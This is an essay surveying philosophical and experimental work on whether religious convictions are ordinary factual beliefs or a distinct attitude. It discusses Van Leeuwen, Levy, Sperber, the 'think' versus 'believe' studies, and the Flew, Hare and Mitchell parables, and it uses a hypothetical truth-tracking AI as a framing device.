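If people use "believe" for attitudes they adopt for the sake of identity or loyalty, they should use it that way outside religion too. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, tested this with 383 American adults. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his childhood friend John stole money from a charity. Some participants read that Adam doubts the rumour because it doesn't fit what he knows about John, and that he would accept strong evidence of John's guilt. Others read that Adam wants to be loyal and would have trouble accepting John's guilt even with strong evidence. Other stories involved religious faith, a teacher's commitment to her students, and a person's wish to be true to herself.

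The odds that a participant chose "believes" over "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high for characters like the loyal Adam. Participants were also more likely to say that such a character had "decided to believe" the claim, rather than decided *whether* to believe it, and less likely to describe the belief as a probability. But most participants chose "believes" overall, so the verb is weak evidence about any one person.

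A second experiment reversed the inference. In a survey, Alex says, "I believe that there is alien life on Earth", and Blaine says, "I think that there is alien life on Earth." Participants judged that Blaine was more likely to give up the idea if the evidence went against it, and more interested in having accurate beliefs. But the researchers had told participants that one person would change their view and the other would resist. Only the verb distinguished Alex from Blaine, so participants had to use it or guess.

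In a third experiment, participants judged which of the two had later taken a particular action. One action was an anonymous $1,000 donation to research on protecting humans from aliens, which would be wasted if aliens didn't exist. The other was becoming a spokesperson for a group of alien enthusiasts. Participants leaned towards Alex in both cases, but less strongly for the donation. They seem to expect someone who says "I believe" to be more committed in general, and especially likely to show it in public.

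These results are evidence about how people understand each other, but weaker evidence about Sam. Participants learned from the story that the loyal Adam would resist evidence, and their choice of verb reflected that. The experiment doesn't show that religious people resist evidence. Participants might also think that Adam has an ordinary belief that loyalty is distorting. Vesga and colleagues didn't design their studies to rule this out, but they doubt it because other research finds that many people consider loyalty a good reason to believe something. Those people would be unlikely to see its influence as a distortion.

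### What else the verb could signal

Levy doesn't dispute that people choose different verbs. In a footnote to *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, he says they are responding to the content of the attitude, not its kind. In *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024), he makes a similar claim about how religious people act and draw inferences.

The aspirin stories are the best answer to Levy, because Terry and Kerry have the same view about aspirin. But Levy seems partly right. The gap between religious and factual cases was 71 percentage points when Heiphetz and colleagues let the content vary, but 36 when they kept it the same. People chose "believe" more often for Kerry and the other matter-of-fact characters than they had for plain facts, perhaps because "aspirin is not a cure" is easier to dispute than a sentence about George Washington.

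Levy could also point out that the stories differ in content even if they end with the same few words. Terry's story mentions a church and prayer. English speakers hear "believe" in creeds and call religious people "believers", so the word may come to mind whenever religion does. The story about Adam and John avoids this problem because it isn't about religion, but people also talk about believing *in* their friends, which may make "believe" feel right for a loyal friend.

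Another possibility is that "believe" signals doubt, as in "I believe the party is on Friday." Heiphetz and colleagues tested this by including obscure facts, such as that cassiterite is the chief source of tin. If "believe" signals doubt, people should use it more often for cassiterite than for Washington, but they didn't when they had to choose between the two verbs. The test is imperfect because the sentence was about what someone called Nick thinks, and Nick may be sure of the fact even if participants aren't. But Vesga and colleagues asked about certainty directly, and participants judged the person who said "I believe" to be *more* certain than the one who said "I think". The main results also held when the researchers adjusted for certainty, so doubt is a poor explanation.

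People also don't seem to use "believe" to distance themselves from claims they reject. If they did, Christians should use it more for Buddhist claims than for Christian ones. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found the opposite in Ghana and Vanuatu, the sites where their participants were most devoutly Christian.

Controversy is harder to rule out as a reason people say "believe" about religion. The obscure facts don't test for it, because facts about cassiterite aren't controversial. A Christian may be certain of the resurrection and still say "believe" because she knows that other people deny it. Heiphetz and colleagues ran a further study with political convictions, which are controversial, and people used "believe" for these more often than for facts but less often than for religion. We would expect this result if controversy explained part of the difference, but Van Leeuwen would expect it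 too, since he thinks people can make political views sacred.

A more useful test would use disputes that few people build their identity around, such as whether an asteroid or volcanoes did more to kill off the dinosaurs. If people say geologists "believe" their rival theories about as often as they say Christians "believe" in the resurrection, then "believe" probably signals that a claim is disputed. If people mostly say geologists "think" their theories are true, Van Leeuwen's explanation looks better.

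Even then, the result would be about how speakers understand minds, and speakers could be wrong. Heiphetz and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their claim about words and still deny that there are two attitudes. They think the two-attitude view explains the pattern more naturally, since people are generally good at telling what others believe from what they only imagine. This gives the view some support, though less than evidence about what believers themselves do would.

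The studies also make Van Leeuwen's terminology awkward. Burley, in *Is There Such a Thing as Religious Belief?*, finds it curious that Van Leeuwen prefers "credence" for convictions that ordinary speakers report with "believes". In everyday English, Sam is the one who believes, while Jennifer only thinks. Van Leeuwen can define technical terms however he likes, but these experiments don't support the claim that religious people don't "really believe", because the participants said that they do.

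### Can both sides be right?

If an AI promised to agree with you if you're right, most people would understand the promise when the question was the boiling point of water, but it would make little sense when the question was whether pink is prettier than green. Whether people say "think" or "believe" doesn't show which of these questions they consider religion to be like.

In 2013, Larisa Heiphetz, Elizabeth Spelke, Paul Harris and Mahzarin Banaji told adults and children aged 5 to 10 about two people who disagreed, and asked whether only one of them could be right. According to Vesga and colleagues' summary, both age groups said that two people can't both be right if they disagree about a fact, such as whether germs are very big or very small, but can if they disagree about which colour is prettiest. Answers about religious disagreements, such as whether there is one God or many, fell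 in between. Later studies have also found that children and adults are more likely to say that both sides can be right about religion than about science or other factual matters.

Heiphetz and the same co-authors offered a possible reason in 2014. People think a factual claim reveals more about the world than about the speaker, while a religious claim reveals a moderate amount about both. When Sam says that Jesus is alive, his listeners learn something about Sam, and what they learn about him can be true even if a Muslim neighbour says something incompatible.

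Vesga and colleagues take the 2013 results to suggest that people don't see such convictions as aiming at truth, but there are more ordinary explanations. "They can both be right" may be a loose way of saying that either could be right, for all anyone knows. Children may have learned that it is rude to tell other people their religion is wrong. And the question of whether there is one God or many allows a compromise, since some Hindus regard their many gods as forms of a single one. Asking whether Jesus died on the cross would be a clearer test, because it is hard to see how both answers could be true.

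An average answer in the middle could mean that most people are torn, or that some treat religion as fact and others as taste. Someone who thinks only one side can be right about the crucifixion can hope that a truth-tracking AI will vindicate him. People who think both sides can be right have less to gain, and they may feel that an AI which gives the Christian and the Muslim the same answer has misunderstood the question.

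We can't tell which group Sam is in from his use of "believe". In preliminary work, Vesga and colleagues found no association between people's choice of "think" or "believe" and whether they regarded a claim as an objective matter of fact. So Sam could hold his conviction as part of who he is, and say "believe" as people do for such convictions, while still insisting that his Muslim neighbour is mistaken about what happened on the cross. In that case, he can make sense of an AI's promise to agree with him if he's right, even if Van Leeuwen is correct about his attitude.

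## The case that religious convictions are ordinary beliefs

If Sam simply believes that Jesus is alive, something other than his attitude must explain why he treats the claim so differently from news about Thatcher. Several philosophers and psychologists think the explanation is fairly ordinary. Sam got his doctrine from people he trusts and understands parts of it poorly, as he does with most of what he believes about physics and the economy.

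### Half-understood doctrines

A girl at a Catholic school learns that God is three persons in one. She couldn't say what would be different if God were two persons, or four. But she is sure that the Church teaches there are three, and that what the Church teaches is true.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, distinguishes two kinds of belief. The mind forms intuitive beliefs automatically. For example, a girl who sees the priest at the altar believes he is there. A reflective belief is embedded in another belief that gives a reason to accept it. The girl can accept that "God is three persons in one" because she believes that what the Church teaches is true, even before she knows what the sentence means. Similarly, a patient can believe that she has idiopathic neutropenia because her doctor said so, and look the words up later.

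Sperber argues that people can accept a claim as true because they trust its source, even if they only half understand it. They can infer little from the parts they don't understand, and those parts give them little to act on. Many religious doctrines are like this, so we should expect them to have patchy effects on what believers infer and do, even when believers sincerely hold them to be true.

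Sperber's best-known example comes from his fieldwork among the Dorze of Ethiopia. They told him that leopards are Christians and keep the fasts of the Ethiopian Orthodox Church, yet they guarded their animals as carefully on fast days as on any other. They knew from experience that leopards are always dangerous and had learned from tradition that leopards fast, but they hadn't worked out how both could be true.

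Because Sperber recognises two kinds of belief, Levy groups him with Van Leeuwen as a "belief splitter". But Sperber divides beliefs differently. He classes belief in the Trinity as reflective, like a student's belief that E=mc² when she accepts it on her teacher's word, and so groups it with physics rather than make-believe. Baumard and Boyer (2013), in *Religious Beliefs as Reflective Elaborations on Intuitions*, add that reflective beliefs can build on intuitive ones. For example, someone who feels watched may come to accept, on reflection, that an ancestor is watching.

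Van Leeuwen's best answer is that much of religion is easy to understand, which is also what he told Levy about "God is watching". He also borrows Sperber's earlier remark that people regard their factual beliefs as plain knowledge and call their other beliefs "convictions" or "opinions". But a physicist may call her view of dark matter an opinion because the evidence is incomplete, not because she is pretending.

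### Trust and thin content

In 2017 Levy argued mainly from how easily people process religious ideas. His later work relies more on where beliefs come from and how much they contain. In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, Levy (2024) compares beliefs to maps that people steer by. A treasure map in a pirate story that reads only "30 paces from the big palm tree" is a poor map, but it is still a map. Someone with a sketchy belief in evolution might vote against a creationist yet see nothing wrong with the idea that viruses mutate on purpose. Likewise, a Catholic who leaves the Trinity to theologians might recognise that denying it is heresy but get no further on her own.

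Levy's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief represents how the world is, and people use it to steer by.
2. People form many beliefs by trusting someone better placed to judge, and often learn little more than the bare claim.
3. A bare claim suggests few actions or inferences, and people can reasonably discount objections from those they trust less than their source.
4. Religious doctrines often reach believers in this way.
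5. So when believers fail to act on a doctrine, or keep it despite an objection, this is poor evidence that they don't believe it.

In his reply to Sommer, Levy supports the third premise with the case of an acquaintance who can't find work and says the economy is in a dire state. You may sympathise and still think unemployment is low, because economists have seen far more of the evidence. You assume the experts would already have dealt with any good objection. A Christian who can't answer an argument against the resurrection can reason the same way, since theologians have had nearly two thousand years to hear it.

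Levy accuses Van Leeuwen of the "factual belief fallacy fallacy", the mistake of thinking that every genuine belief must resemble the belief that there is beer in the fridge. He also objects to treating vulnerability to special authority as a mark of religious credence. A patient's belief about her illness also depends on her doctor's authority, and she will drop it if she learns that he mixed up two sets of X-rays. Levy notes that Van Leeuwen no longer uses this mark in his 2023 book, which leaves group identity and sacred values as the main features that distinguish religious credence from ordinary imagining.

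Levy's conclusion is more modest than the title of his 2017 paper, *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*. In *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*, he says that content explains "many (but far from all)" of the cases in which religious people don't act or infer as believers should. He also describes "shmeliefs", which are imaginings that begin in play and that people come to mistake for beliefs. His main examples involve conspiracy theorists. He allows that shmeliefs may be common in religion too, but argues that lapses in acting on complicated doctrines can't show that they are.

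Levy's view is closer to Van Leeuwen's than either suggests. Both think that people can sincerely report an imaginative state as a belief. Van Leeuwen thinks such people usually know at some level that they don't factually believe it, while Levy thinks they have mostly lost track of this. They also disagree about how much of religion consists of such imaginative states.

Levy's further explanation is that some people don't believe what they tell researchers. He and his colleagues asked people about an invented plot in which the Canadian military was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons for an invasion. Of the 104 people who endorsed it, 68% also called man-made global warming a hoax, compared with 14% of the 940 who rejected it. Many of the 104 were presumably joking or not paying attention. Surveys of religion could have the same problem, though joking is unlikely to explain decades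 of church attendance.

### Loyalty

Van Leeuwen, in *Group identity and the willful subversion of rationality*, replies that Levy has missed the point of religious conviction. He borrows a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a robber threatens to kill Parfit's children unless Parfit opens his safe. Parfit swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying.

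Van Leeuwen thinks that belonging to a group can also require a kind of irrationality. If you stay only because the evidence and your interests favour staying, the other members know you may leave when either changes, so someone who will keep the creed whatever happens is a safer ally. He calls this "p-irrationality" ("p" for "purposeful"), although the believer needn't be conscious of the purpose. He agrees with Levy that religious people are generally rational, but says that a theory about reasonable trust in pastors leaves out this kind of irrationality.

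In John's Gospel, the apostle Thomas won't believe that Jesus has risen until he sees him, and Jesus tells him that those who believe without seeing are blessed. Van Leeuwen takes Jesus to be recommending a different way of believing, one that sidesteps evidence. But the other disciples had already told Thomas that they had seen Jesus, so Levy could read the rebuke to mean that Thomas should have trusted them. Just after this, the Gospel's author says he has written his account so that readers may believe, which sounds like testimony.

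The argument also doesn't rule out that loyalty distorts an ordinary belief instead of producing a separate attitude. Levy mentions philosophers who think people can genuinely believe something partly because doing so signals commitment to a group. Such a belief would resist evidence but still guide action in every setting. So p-irrationality could explain why Sam ignores objections without showing that he has a religious credence. To show that, Van Leeuwen would still need the evidence about settings, which is inconclusive.

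### Evidence out of reach

The psychologist Joseph Sommer looks for the difference outside the believer's mind. His *In the Mind or in the World* (2026) argues that beliefs differ in how local their evidence is. You can check a deduction with what is in front of you, and you can see whether a cup is on the table. But the evidence about a government's economic policy is scattered across millions of people, so each person sees at most a little of it.

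People often pass on conclusions without the evidence behind them. Sommer calls this "uncertainty absorption", a term from March and Simon's 1958 work on organisations. For example, a manager may receive a sales forecast of 10,000 units without hearing about the guesses that produced it. Similarly, when Sam hears in a sermon that the risen Jesus appeared to 500 people, he can't question any of them.

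Sommer's premises are that people tend to agree and revise their beliefs where evidence is local, and that they argue and resist changing their minds where it isn't, in politics as well as religion. Someone who knows they have seen only a fraction of the evidence can reasonably keep a belief they can't defend, because the rest may support it. They may also lack cues to act on the belief. If the evidence for religious claims is mostly non-local, we can explain why religious convictions seem different from ordinary beliefs without assuming that they are a different kind of attitude.

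Levy thinks the real cause is deference, and that what Sommer has picked out merely tends to accompany it. The evidence for a mathematical proof is entirely local, but most of us still have to take a mathematician's word for it. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct solution to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, more than 10,000 people, some with doctorates in mathematics, wrote to deride her. They had all the evidence they needed, but would have done better to defer to her.

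According to Levy, Sommer admits that locality can't readily explain two of Van Leeuwen's findings, that religious convictions often fail to govern inference and that people choose different verbs for them. In *Information about a human mind versus the world*, a commentary on Sommer, Solomon (2026) proposes another factor, whether a belief is informative about a person's mind or about the world. Solomon's earlier studies, published under the name Heiphetz, found that people think religious claims reveal something about both.

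Van Leeuwen's strongest reply to Sommer would probably be that God is supposed to be everywhere. If Sam factually believes that God is in the office, he already has a reason to behave well there. Non-local evidence for a belief also doesn't make people reverent about it. Almost no one can check the evidence for the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, but nobody feels disloyal when astronomers revise the figure. Sommer could answer that God, unlike Andromeda, makes demands of us, which would be a difference in the content of the beliefs.

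### Claims about the world

Ryan (2024), in *Credo in unam credentiam*, makes a more general case. His premises are roughly these:

1. Beliefs are attitudes that aim to represent the world correctly and that guide action together with desires.
2. A difference in content doesn't make a different kind of belief, since any two beliefs differ in content.
3. Many religious people intend their claims to be true of a reality that doesn't depend on them.
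4. The other features that scholars have thought distinctive of religious belief also occur in non-religious beliefs.
5. So religious beliefs are standard beliefs.

To support the third premise, Ryan points to philosophers who argue for God's existence from evidence or by deduction. He also quotes José Maria de Almeida Garrett, who was in the crowd at Fátima in Portugal on 13 October 1917 and reported that the sun whirled and seemed to come loose from the sky. Garrett insisted he had been calm and said he had never seen anything like it before or since. He may have been wrong about the sun, but he was plainly trying to describe what had happened.

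Ryan goes through thirteen proposed features of religious belief and points out that some of these also appear outside religion. Citizenship ceremonies have ritual and declarations of loyalty. The rules of cricket make sense only in context. Philosophers who think numbers exist outside space and time can't verify this by observation. Ryan also responds to Van Leeuwen's example of the Itza', who don't worry that the animal they are eating used to be a person. He replies that if the person has really become an animal, eating it isn't cannibalism.

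Van Leeuwen's best answer to the third premise is that philosophers are unusual. Ryan quotes him as saying that the "Evidence Game is played mostly by intellectuals and apologists." Van Leeuwen could add that a claim can describe the world without anyone believing it. For example, "Napoleon wept at Moscow" would be a claim about a real man even if a novelist made it up. Ryan also takes "credence" to mean a degree of confidence, but Van Leeuwen uses the word differently, so part of Ryan's reply doesn't address Van Leeuwen's view.

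Still, Schwitzgebel argues in *Religious Believers Normally Do and Should Want Their Religious Credences to Align* (2024) that believers want their religious convictions to agree with their factual beliefs. If he is right that ordinary believers feel they must choose between Genesis and geology, the third premise has support from people who aren't philosophers.

The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because finding each feature somewhere outside religion doesn't show that the features occur together there. Van Leeuwen claims that the marks of religious credence form a cluster, but Talmont-Kaminski (2016), in a commentary on Van Leeuwen's original paper, objects that Van Leeuwen never shows this. To show it, researchers would have to take a representative sample of people's attitudes in several cultures, check each one for all the marks, and see whether the attitudes fall into two groups.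 Without such evidence, Talmont-Kaminski warns, Van Leeuwen can dismiss any counterexample as not a true religious credence.

Talmont-Kaminski accepts that people treat religious and mundane claims differently but thinks institutions cause much of the difference. When a stranger tells you where to find a petrol station, you can ask whether the location is plausible and whether the stranger is likely to know. Blind review hides the author's name, so scientists concentrate on what a paper claims, whereas the idea of the sacred encourages believers to concentrate on who is speaking. He thinks this helps to preserve beliefs that are useful because they make people cooperate, whether or not they are true. But a threat of divine punishment only works on people who regard the punishment as a real possibility, so their attitude can't be very different from belief.

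Szocik makes the simpler objection that believers regard religious claims as just as real as other facts. A religious woman whose prayer for a sick relative goes unanswered may conclude that God is testing her, which is an attempt to explain what happened. Szocik also disputes that people make up religious convictions freely. Van Leeuwen's book gives the terracotta army as an example of such invention, because nothing compelled the Chinese emperor to think that clay soldiers would protect him after death. Szocik says that the emperor already believed in an afterlife and was working out what to do about it, much as two people who believe in climate change may respond to it differently. This doesn't fully answer Van Leeuwen, because believing that clay soldiers can fight is more than a plan of action.

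Van Leeuwen replies that content and attitude both matter, and that Szocik himself says people can take different attitudes to religious ideas. If so, Szocik can't also hold that only content separates religious convictions from factual beliefs.

### Dying for a doctrine

Some Jehovah's Witnesses have died after refusing transfusions of donated blood, which they understand the Bible to forbid. This looks like strong evidence of ordinary belief, because the patients act on their conviction outside a religious setting, when they have every reason to drop a pretence. In *I'm a philosopher! I haz a paper with Maarten Boudry* (2015), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, Coyne argues more generally that believers in many circumstances act as if they think their beliefs are true.

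Van Leeuwen also expects believers to make sacrifices. He thinks they treat some things as sacred and won't trade them for other benefits. He also thinks a sacrifice proves loyalty, because a half-hearted member wouldn't make it, and can cut the person off from other groups. On this view, the patient refuses blood because accepting it would betray who she is, and she doesn't have to be calculating what God will do to her.

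The size of the sacrifice can't settle the matter, and it doesn't even show that she is confident. Suppose she expects to live another 30 years if she survives, and refusing blood raises her risk of dying now by 50 percentage points. Refusing then shortens her life by 15 years on average. Suppose she also thinks that she might lose her place in paradise if she accepts blood, and she values that place as much as 10,000 years of life. Refusing is the better choice if she thinks the chance of losing it is above 0.15%, or about 1 in 670. Few patients reason like this, but the example shows that someone can make a huge sacrifice for a factual belief she holds only weakly.

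Levy's own examples also count against treating sacrifice as proof of belief. Levy thinks some of those who invaded the US Capitol over the supposedly stolen 2020 election were acting on shmeliefs, even though they suffered serious consequences. If people can become that absorbed in something they are imagining, martyrs might too.

Seeing what changes a believer's decision would be more informative. Van Leeuwen says that people acting on religious credence don't respond to benefits and drawbacks. Suppose a man would rather die than renounce his faith. We could ask whether he would still refuse if he were certain that God would immediately forgive him. If so, he isn't acting from fear of punishment, but he might be acting from love. People die for their children and their comrades, and nobody doubts that they factually believe those people exist. A martyr may be loyal to God in the same way,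 and not only to other believers.

Looking at decisions made in secret would help a little in choosing between the two views. A Witness who refuses blood when no other Witness could ever find out isn't trying to impress them, though Van Leeuwen could say that she is protecting her own sense of who she is. If many Witnesses accepted blood in secret, this would fit his account better than the view that they firmly believe God forbids it, unless fear of death had overcome them.

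Believers don't always act as if their convictions were true, which is hard to explain on the view that these are ordinary beliefs. Leng, in *Is the Pope Catholic*, argues that the way many believers grieve and face death looks more like deep immersion in make-believe than full belief. For example, Sam may be distraught when his mother dies even though he is sure she is in heaven. But he may be distraught because he misses her, as he would if she had emigrated for good. He may also fear his own death because evolution has made that fear very hard to shift, whatever he thinks comes afterwards.

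Hell is a harder case for Levy. According to the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, senior Democrats were abusing children at a named pizzeria in Washington. Levy estimates from polls that several hundred thousand believers lived within easy driving distance. Almost none tried to rescue the children, so he concludes that most didn't really believe the theory. Many Christians say that their unbelieving neighbours are heading for eternal torment, but make small talk with them instead of warning them. By Levy's reasoning, many of these Christians don't really believe it either. He can't easily attribute their silence to thin content, because it is fairly clear what torment is and why one should warn people about it. He could say that they expect a warning to fail, or that they leave the matter to God. Some Christians do spend their lives as missionaries, as we would expect of people who believed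 in hell as a plain fact.

### Which believers, and which doctrines?

Missionaries may have a different attitude to the doctrine of hell than people who never mention it. In his review of *Religion as Make-Believe*, Schwitzgebel accepts that the attitude Van Leeuwen describes is real. For example, someone at a Passover meal may say that God spared the firstborn sons of Israel, and freely agree the next day that it never happened. But some creationists reject mainstream geology because it conflicts with what they think happened. Schwitzgebel objects that the book offers no systematic evidence of how many believers are of each sort, although its title suggests that make-believe is typical.

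Van Leeuwen writes that "many (and probably most)" people process religious ideas on two maps. He also says researchers should investigate this community by community, without assuming either one map or two by default. That is a reasonable way to do research, but it means "probably most" is still a guess.

Schwitzgebel also suspects that most attitudes to big questions fall between factual belief and religious credence. For example, a father who thinks his daughter has a great eye for fashion may ignore some evidence against it and partly choose to be convinced. If most religious convictions are like that, how many count as factual beliefs and how many as religious credences would depend on where one draws the line.

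The best evidence about individual believers comes from Luhrmann's fieldwork with the Vineyard, a charismatic evangelical movement in the United States. In *When God Talks Back* (2012), she describes people who worked hard to experience God as a friend. Some poured him a cup of coffee or set aside an evening for a date with him. They practised picking out which of their thoughts came from God, and some were much better at it than others. In one experiment, Luhrmann randomly assigned Christians to about a month of either imaginative prayer or recorded lectures on the Gospels. The prayer group reported more vivid mental images and more unusual experiences, such as hearing a voice when nobody was there.

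Luhrmann argues that people often come to believe because they worship, as well as worshipping because they believe. Van Leeuwen thinks a factual belief, such as belief in gravity, shouldn't take this much work. But the Vineyard members also worried about mishearing God. They asked whether a message fitted the Bible, checked it with friends and waited to see whether it came true. People don't usually do this with an imaginary friend. The members' worship may have been an attempt to *feel* something they already believed, like the smoker who pictures his own lungs.

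In *Sensing the Presence of Gods and Spirits across Cultures and Faiths*, Luhrmann and colleagues (2021) studied more than 2,000 people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. People reported more vivid experiences of gods and spirits if they were easily absorbed in their imagination, or if they thought of the mind as open to outside influence. This shows who has such experiences, but not whether those people treat what they learn from them as fact.

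Age may matter as well. Heiphetz et al. (2014) cite a study by Gottlieb of Jewish pupils in grades 5, 8 and 12 at secular and religious schools in Israel. Older pupils were more likely to take what Gottlieb called a "non-rationalist" view of religious disagreements. Differences between traditions are less clear. The weak results for Ghana in the studies of "think" and "believe" suggest that people there may hold religious ideas more matter-of-factly, but this evidence is about which verbs people choose rather than how they behave.

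One person may also hold different doctrines in different ways. Convictions about the effects of rituals seem closest to factual belief. Talmont-Kaminski points out that people perform rain dances to make it rain, so they have to think about which details of the dance matter, and they can see whether it worked. There is also a scholarly literature on rituals that go wrong, which suggests that participants care about results.

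Levy cites research by Barrett showing that people are far more likely to pray for a cancer to go into remission than for a severed leg to grow back. Van Leeuwen takes this as a sign that factual beliefs limit what people pray for, and that religious credence operates within those limits. But a believer who has heard of many remissions and no regrown legs might conclude that God doesn't regrow legs.

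Claims about the distant past rarely affect what people do day to day, so it is hard to tell what attitude people have toward them. The age of the Earth seldom matters in a creationist accountant's work, but it matters every day for a geologist like Marcus Ross, so researchers who want to study cosmological doctrines should look for people whose work depends on them. Claims about demons are easier to study. In religious settings, one Vineyard member described a shock from a coffee maker as a demonic attack, but elsewhere the member gave an ordinary explanation and repaired the machine. A person could believe both that the wiring was faulty and that a demon took advantage of it, or could mean the remark about the demon only half seriously.

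Sam's religious beliefs may be just as mixed. He could think that Jesus's resurrection is a plain fact, like the stabbing of Julius Caesar, and still be half joking when he says there is a demon in the office printer. Researchers who surveyed him only on whether he was a believer would miss this difference.

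## Faith, commitment and religious speech that states no facts

Van Leeuwen and Levy disagree about Sam's attitude, but both treat "Jesus is alive" as a claim about the world that is either true or false. Several twentieth-century philosophers doubted that such sentences make claims of this kind. Some said that a believer who utters one is declaring how he means to live, or speaking within a story. If so, promising Sam that an AI will agree with him if he's right may make no sense, because his sentence, like a wedding vow, doesn't state a fact he could be right about.

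### The gardener, the dons and the Stranger

In *Theology & Falsification* (1950, reprinted in an anthology in 1971), the British philosophers Flew, Hare and Mitchell use parables to debate whether religious statements assert facts. In the first, two explorers find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but no gardener turns up. The believer says the gardener is invisible, can't be touched and has no scent. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

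This resembles Sagan's later story of the dragon, which Yudkowsky used to illustrate belief in belief. But Yudkowsky drew a conclusion about the dragon owner's mind, whereas Antony Flew drew one about the believer's sentence:

1. To assert that something is so is to deny that it isn't so.
2. Anything that would count against an assertion is therefore part of what the speaker is denying.
3. If nothing would count against it, the speaker is denying nothing.
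4. So the speaker isn't asserting anything either.

Flew's religious example is the claim "God loves us as a father loves his children." A child is dying of throat cancer, and his human father is frantic, but God does nothing that anyone can see. The believer explains that God's love isn't merely human, or that it is inscrutable. Each qualification protects the claim by making it rule out less. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". He thought believers usually stop adding qualifications while the claim still says something, but some continue until it says nothing, without noticing.

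The argument rests on a confusion between what a speaker would accept as evidence against his claim and what would make it false. A mother who will never accept that her son is a thief is still asserting that he isn't one, and she is wrong if he is. A claim can also be true or false even if nobody could ever find evidence about it. One example is the claim that a dinosaur once sneezed where your house stands. The philosopher John Hick later pointed out that Christians expect to learn after they die that they were right, although nobody will learn that they were wrong if there is no afterlife.

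Claims about events do better on Flew's test than claims about God's love. Many Christians would admit that finding Jesus's bones would count against the resurrection.

R. M. Hare accepted Flew's argument and tried to defend religion anyway. He imagined a lunatic who is convinced that all dons, the teachers at Oxford, want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the kindest dons they can find, but he attributes their kindness to cunning. By Flew's test the lunatic asserts nothing, yet he plainly differs from the rest of us. Hare called this conviction a "blik" and said that the rest of us have a sane blik about dons. Hare's trust in the steering of his car was also a blik. Someone without that trust would never get into a car, because no number of safe journeys could prove to them that the steel would hold next time.

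Hare thought it very important to have the right blik. But the lunatic's blik seems wrong because the dons are not plotting to kill him. If so, what he thinks is false, however stubbornly he thinks it. Hare's idea works better for an outlook such as "everything happens by pure chance", which fits any course of events. "Jesus is alive" is more like the lunatic's claim, because it is about what happened to a particular man.

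Basil Mitchell replied that Flew had misdescribed believers. Theologians admit that suffering counts against God's love, which is why they have a problem of evil to discuss. In Mitchell's parable, a partisan in an occupied country spends a night talking to a stranger, who says he commands the resistance and asks the partisan to trust him whatever happens. Afterwards people sometimes see the stranger helping the resistance, and sometimes see him in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. The partisan still says, "He is on our side." He feels the force of the contrary evidence but won't let it settle the matter. Mitchell thought that the partisan would be unreasonable if he dismissed the evidence, and that nobody could say in advance when his continued trust would become silly.

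The partisan's statement can be true, and he might find out after the war whether it was. Mitchell agreed with Flew that religious statements have to be assertions. However, his parable fits trust in God better than belief that God exists, because the partisan has met the Stranger and his friends doubt only the Stranger's loyalty. It is also harder to see why an all-powerful God would have to work undercover, as a resistance leader does.

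### Wittgenstein and the Last Judgement

Ludwig Wittgenstein had gone further than Hare in his 1938 lectures at Cambridge, which survive only in his students' notes. He did not believe in a Last Judgement, but said he would answer "No" if asked whether he contradicted a man who did.

In the lecture *Wittgenstein on Religious Belief*, Hilary Putnam discusses Wittgenstein's comparison between believing in a Last Judgement and believing that a German aeroplane is overhead. If you say there is a plane overhead and I say I'm not so sure, our views are fairly close. If you say you believe in a Last Judgement and I give the same answer, there is an enormous gulf between us, because I have treated your faith as a prediction. Wittgenstein thought that such a faith shows in how it regulates a person's whole life. The believer gives up pleasures for it and takes risks that he wouldn't take for things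 he considers much better established.

In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a man who falls ill wonders what he has done to deserve it, while someone else never thinks of illness in that way. Wittgenstein said that the two think entirely differently, but that we can't yet say they believe different things.

Putnam takes Wittgenstein to mean that the believer and the atheist talk past each other. Some interpreters think this is because religious words have meanings that an outsider can't grasp without converting. Kusch (2011), in *Disagreement and Picture in Wittgenstein's 'Lectures on Religious Belief'*, argues instead that Wittgenstein understood the words and lacked only the believer's attitude. On Kusch's reading, Wittgenstein distinguished ordinary beliefs, which people call opinions or hypotheses and support with evidence, from "extraordinary" ones, which they call faith or dogma.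 Someone could then coherently have faith that there will be a Last Judgement and also hold the hypothesis that there won't be one.

This is very close to Van Leeuwen's two maps. It also means that the believer's utterance can be true or false. If the faith and the hypothesis have the same content and no Judgement ever comes, what the believer has faith in is false. An atheist can contradict that content without sharing the believer's attitude.

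If outsiders can't grasp what a religious claim means, we can't say what would make it true, and an AI could hardly tell the rest of us whether the believer was right. But believers can usually explain much of what they mean. When a believer says that God's eye sees everything, Wittgenstein asks whether he is going to talk about eyebrows too. The believer isn't, but he does conclude that he can't hide what he has done. A listener can find out how much he is claiming by asking which conclusions he draws.

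Radford (1975) objects in *Religious Belief and Contradiction* that our experience seems to conflict with the claim that nobody can contradict a believer, especially if we have left a religion ourselves. A woman who no longer believes in the Last Judgement will normally say that she has changed her mind about whether it will happen, so she seems to be contradicting what she used to believe.

Wittgenstein accepted that some Christians describe the resurrection as a historical event and offer evidence for it. According to Burley, he still distinguished their belief from ordinary historical belief, because even the most certain fact of ordinary history is unlikely to make anyone want to transform their life. But some ordinary facts can do this. A man who learns from an archive that his family's fortune came from slavery may give it away. The resurrection would change more lives than the date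 of a battle because it would matter more if it were true, and Sam can think it matters more while believing it in the ordinary way.

### A way of life with stories attached

In 1955 the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed that religious assertions are declarations of intent, so a Christian who says "God is love" is declaring his intention to follow an "agapeistic" way of life, one of selfless love. *Propositional Element in Religious Belief* quotes Braithwaite's view that the main use of such assertions is "to announce allegiance to a set of moral principles". He thought conversion supported this, because it changes what a person wills but may not change what he thinks is true.

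A Buddhist might intend to live in much the same way. To tell the two religions apart, Braithwaite added that each believer associates his way of life with certain stories. The Christian thinks about the stories in the Gospels, which he doesn't have to believe, and finds that they help him keep to his resolution.

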